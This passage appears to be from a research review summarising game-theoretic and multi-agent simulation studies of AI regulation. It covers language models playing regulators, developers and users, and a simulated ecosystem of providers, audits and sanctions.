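In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had language models play a regulator, an AI developer and a user. If the user trusted the AI, a developer that followed the rules earned 3.5 points. One that broke them earned 4 if the regulator was lenient and 2.5 if it was strict. Following the rules therefore earned more on average only if the chance of facing a strict regulator was above one in three.

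The regulator also needed a reason to enforce the rules. When the deduction for enforcement was high, the regulator lost 5.5 points for catching an unsafe developer, so it ended up worse off unless the government's reward was larger. When GPT-4o played all three roles and users did not consider the regulator's reputation, regulators tended to enforce more often if the reward was larger. Letting users see that reputation encouraged trust and safe development with GPT-4o, but led to little trust with Mistral Large. The punishment was always the same size, so the game did not test escalating sanctions.

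Language models may also be poor stand-ins for companies. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) tested them on an AI race game and found that a model could remember the rules well but still lose track of the game or miscalculate its expected payoff. Presenting the same game differently could also change a model's later choices.

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, October 2026) has the most detailed set of sanctions. It simulates six AI providers, 51 customer groups, funders, the media and a regulator over 40 monthly rounds. The regulator can ask for a voluntary commitment, publish an advisory, require safety disclosures, commission an audit or impose a sanction modelled on EU fines. An audit reduces the provider's research efficiency by 15% for three months, and a sanction also cuts its outside funding by 10%. After a critical incident,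 the regulator can skip these steps and open an emergency investigation, but its audits cannot block a deployment.

In one run, the leading provider lost 36 percentage points of market share in one month after a critical incident, and the regulator commissioned an audit only five months later. Dave and colleagues chose how strongly each side reacts, so this does not show that markets discipline providers better than regulators do. In the version where providers follow fixed rules, a critical incident makes a provider move 12% of its budget from research to safety, while recent interventions by the regulator can move at most 6%.

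The experiment compared public and secret benchmarks, not different sequences of sanctions. Dave and colleagues suggest using the simulation to study whether audits can enforce voluntary safety commitments. To compare a restriction with a fine, they would also have to let the regulator keep a model off the market.
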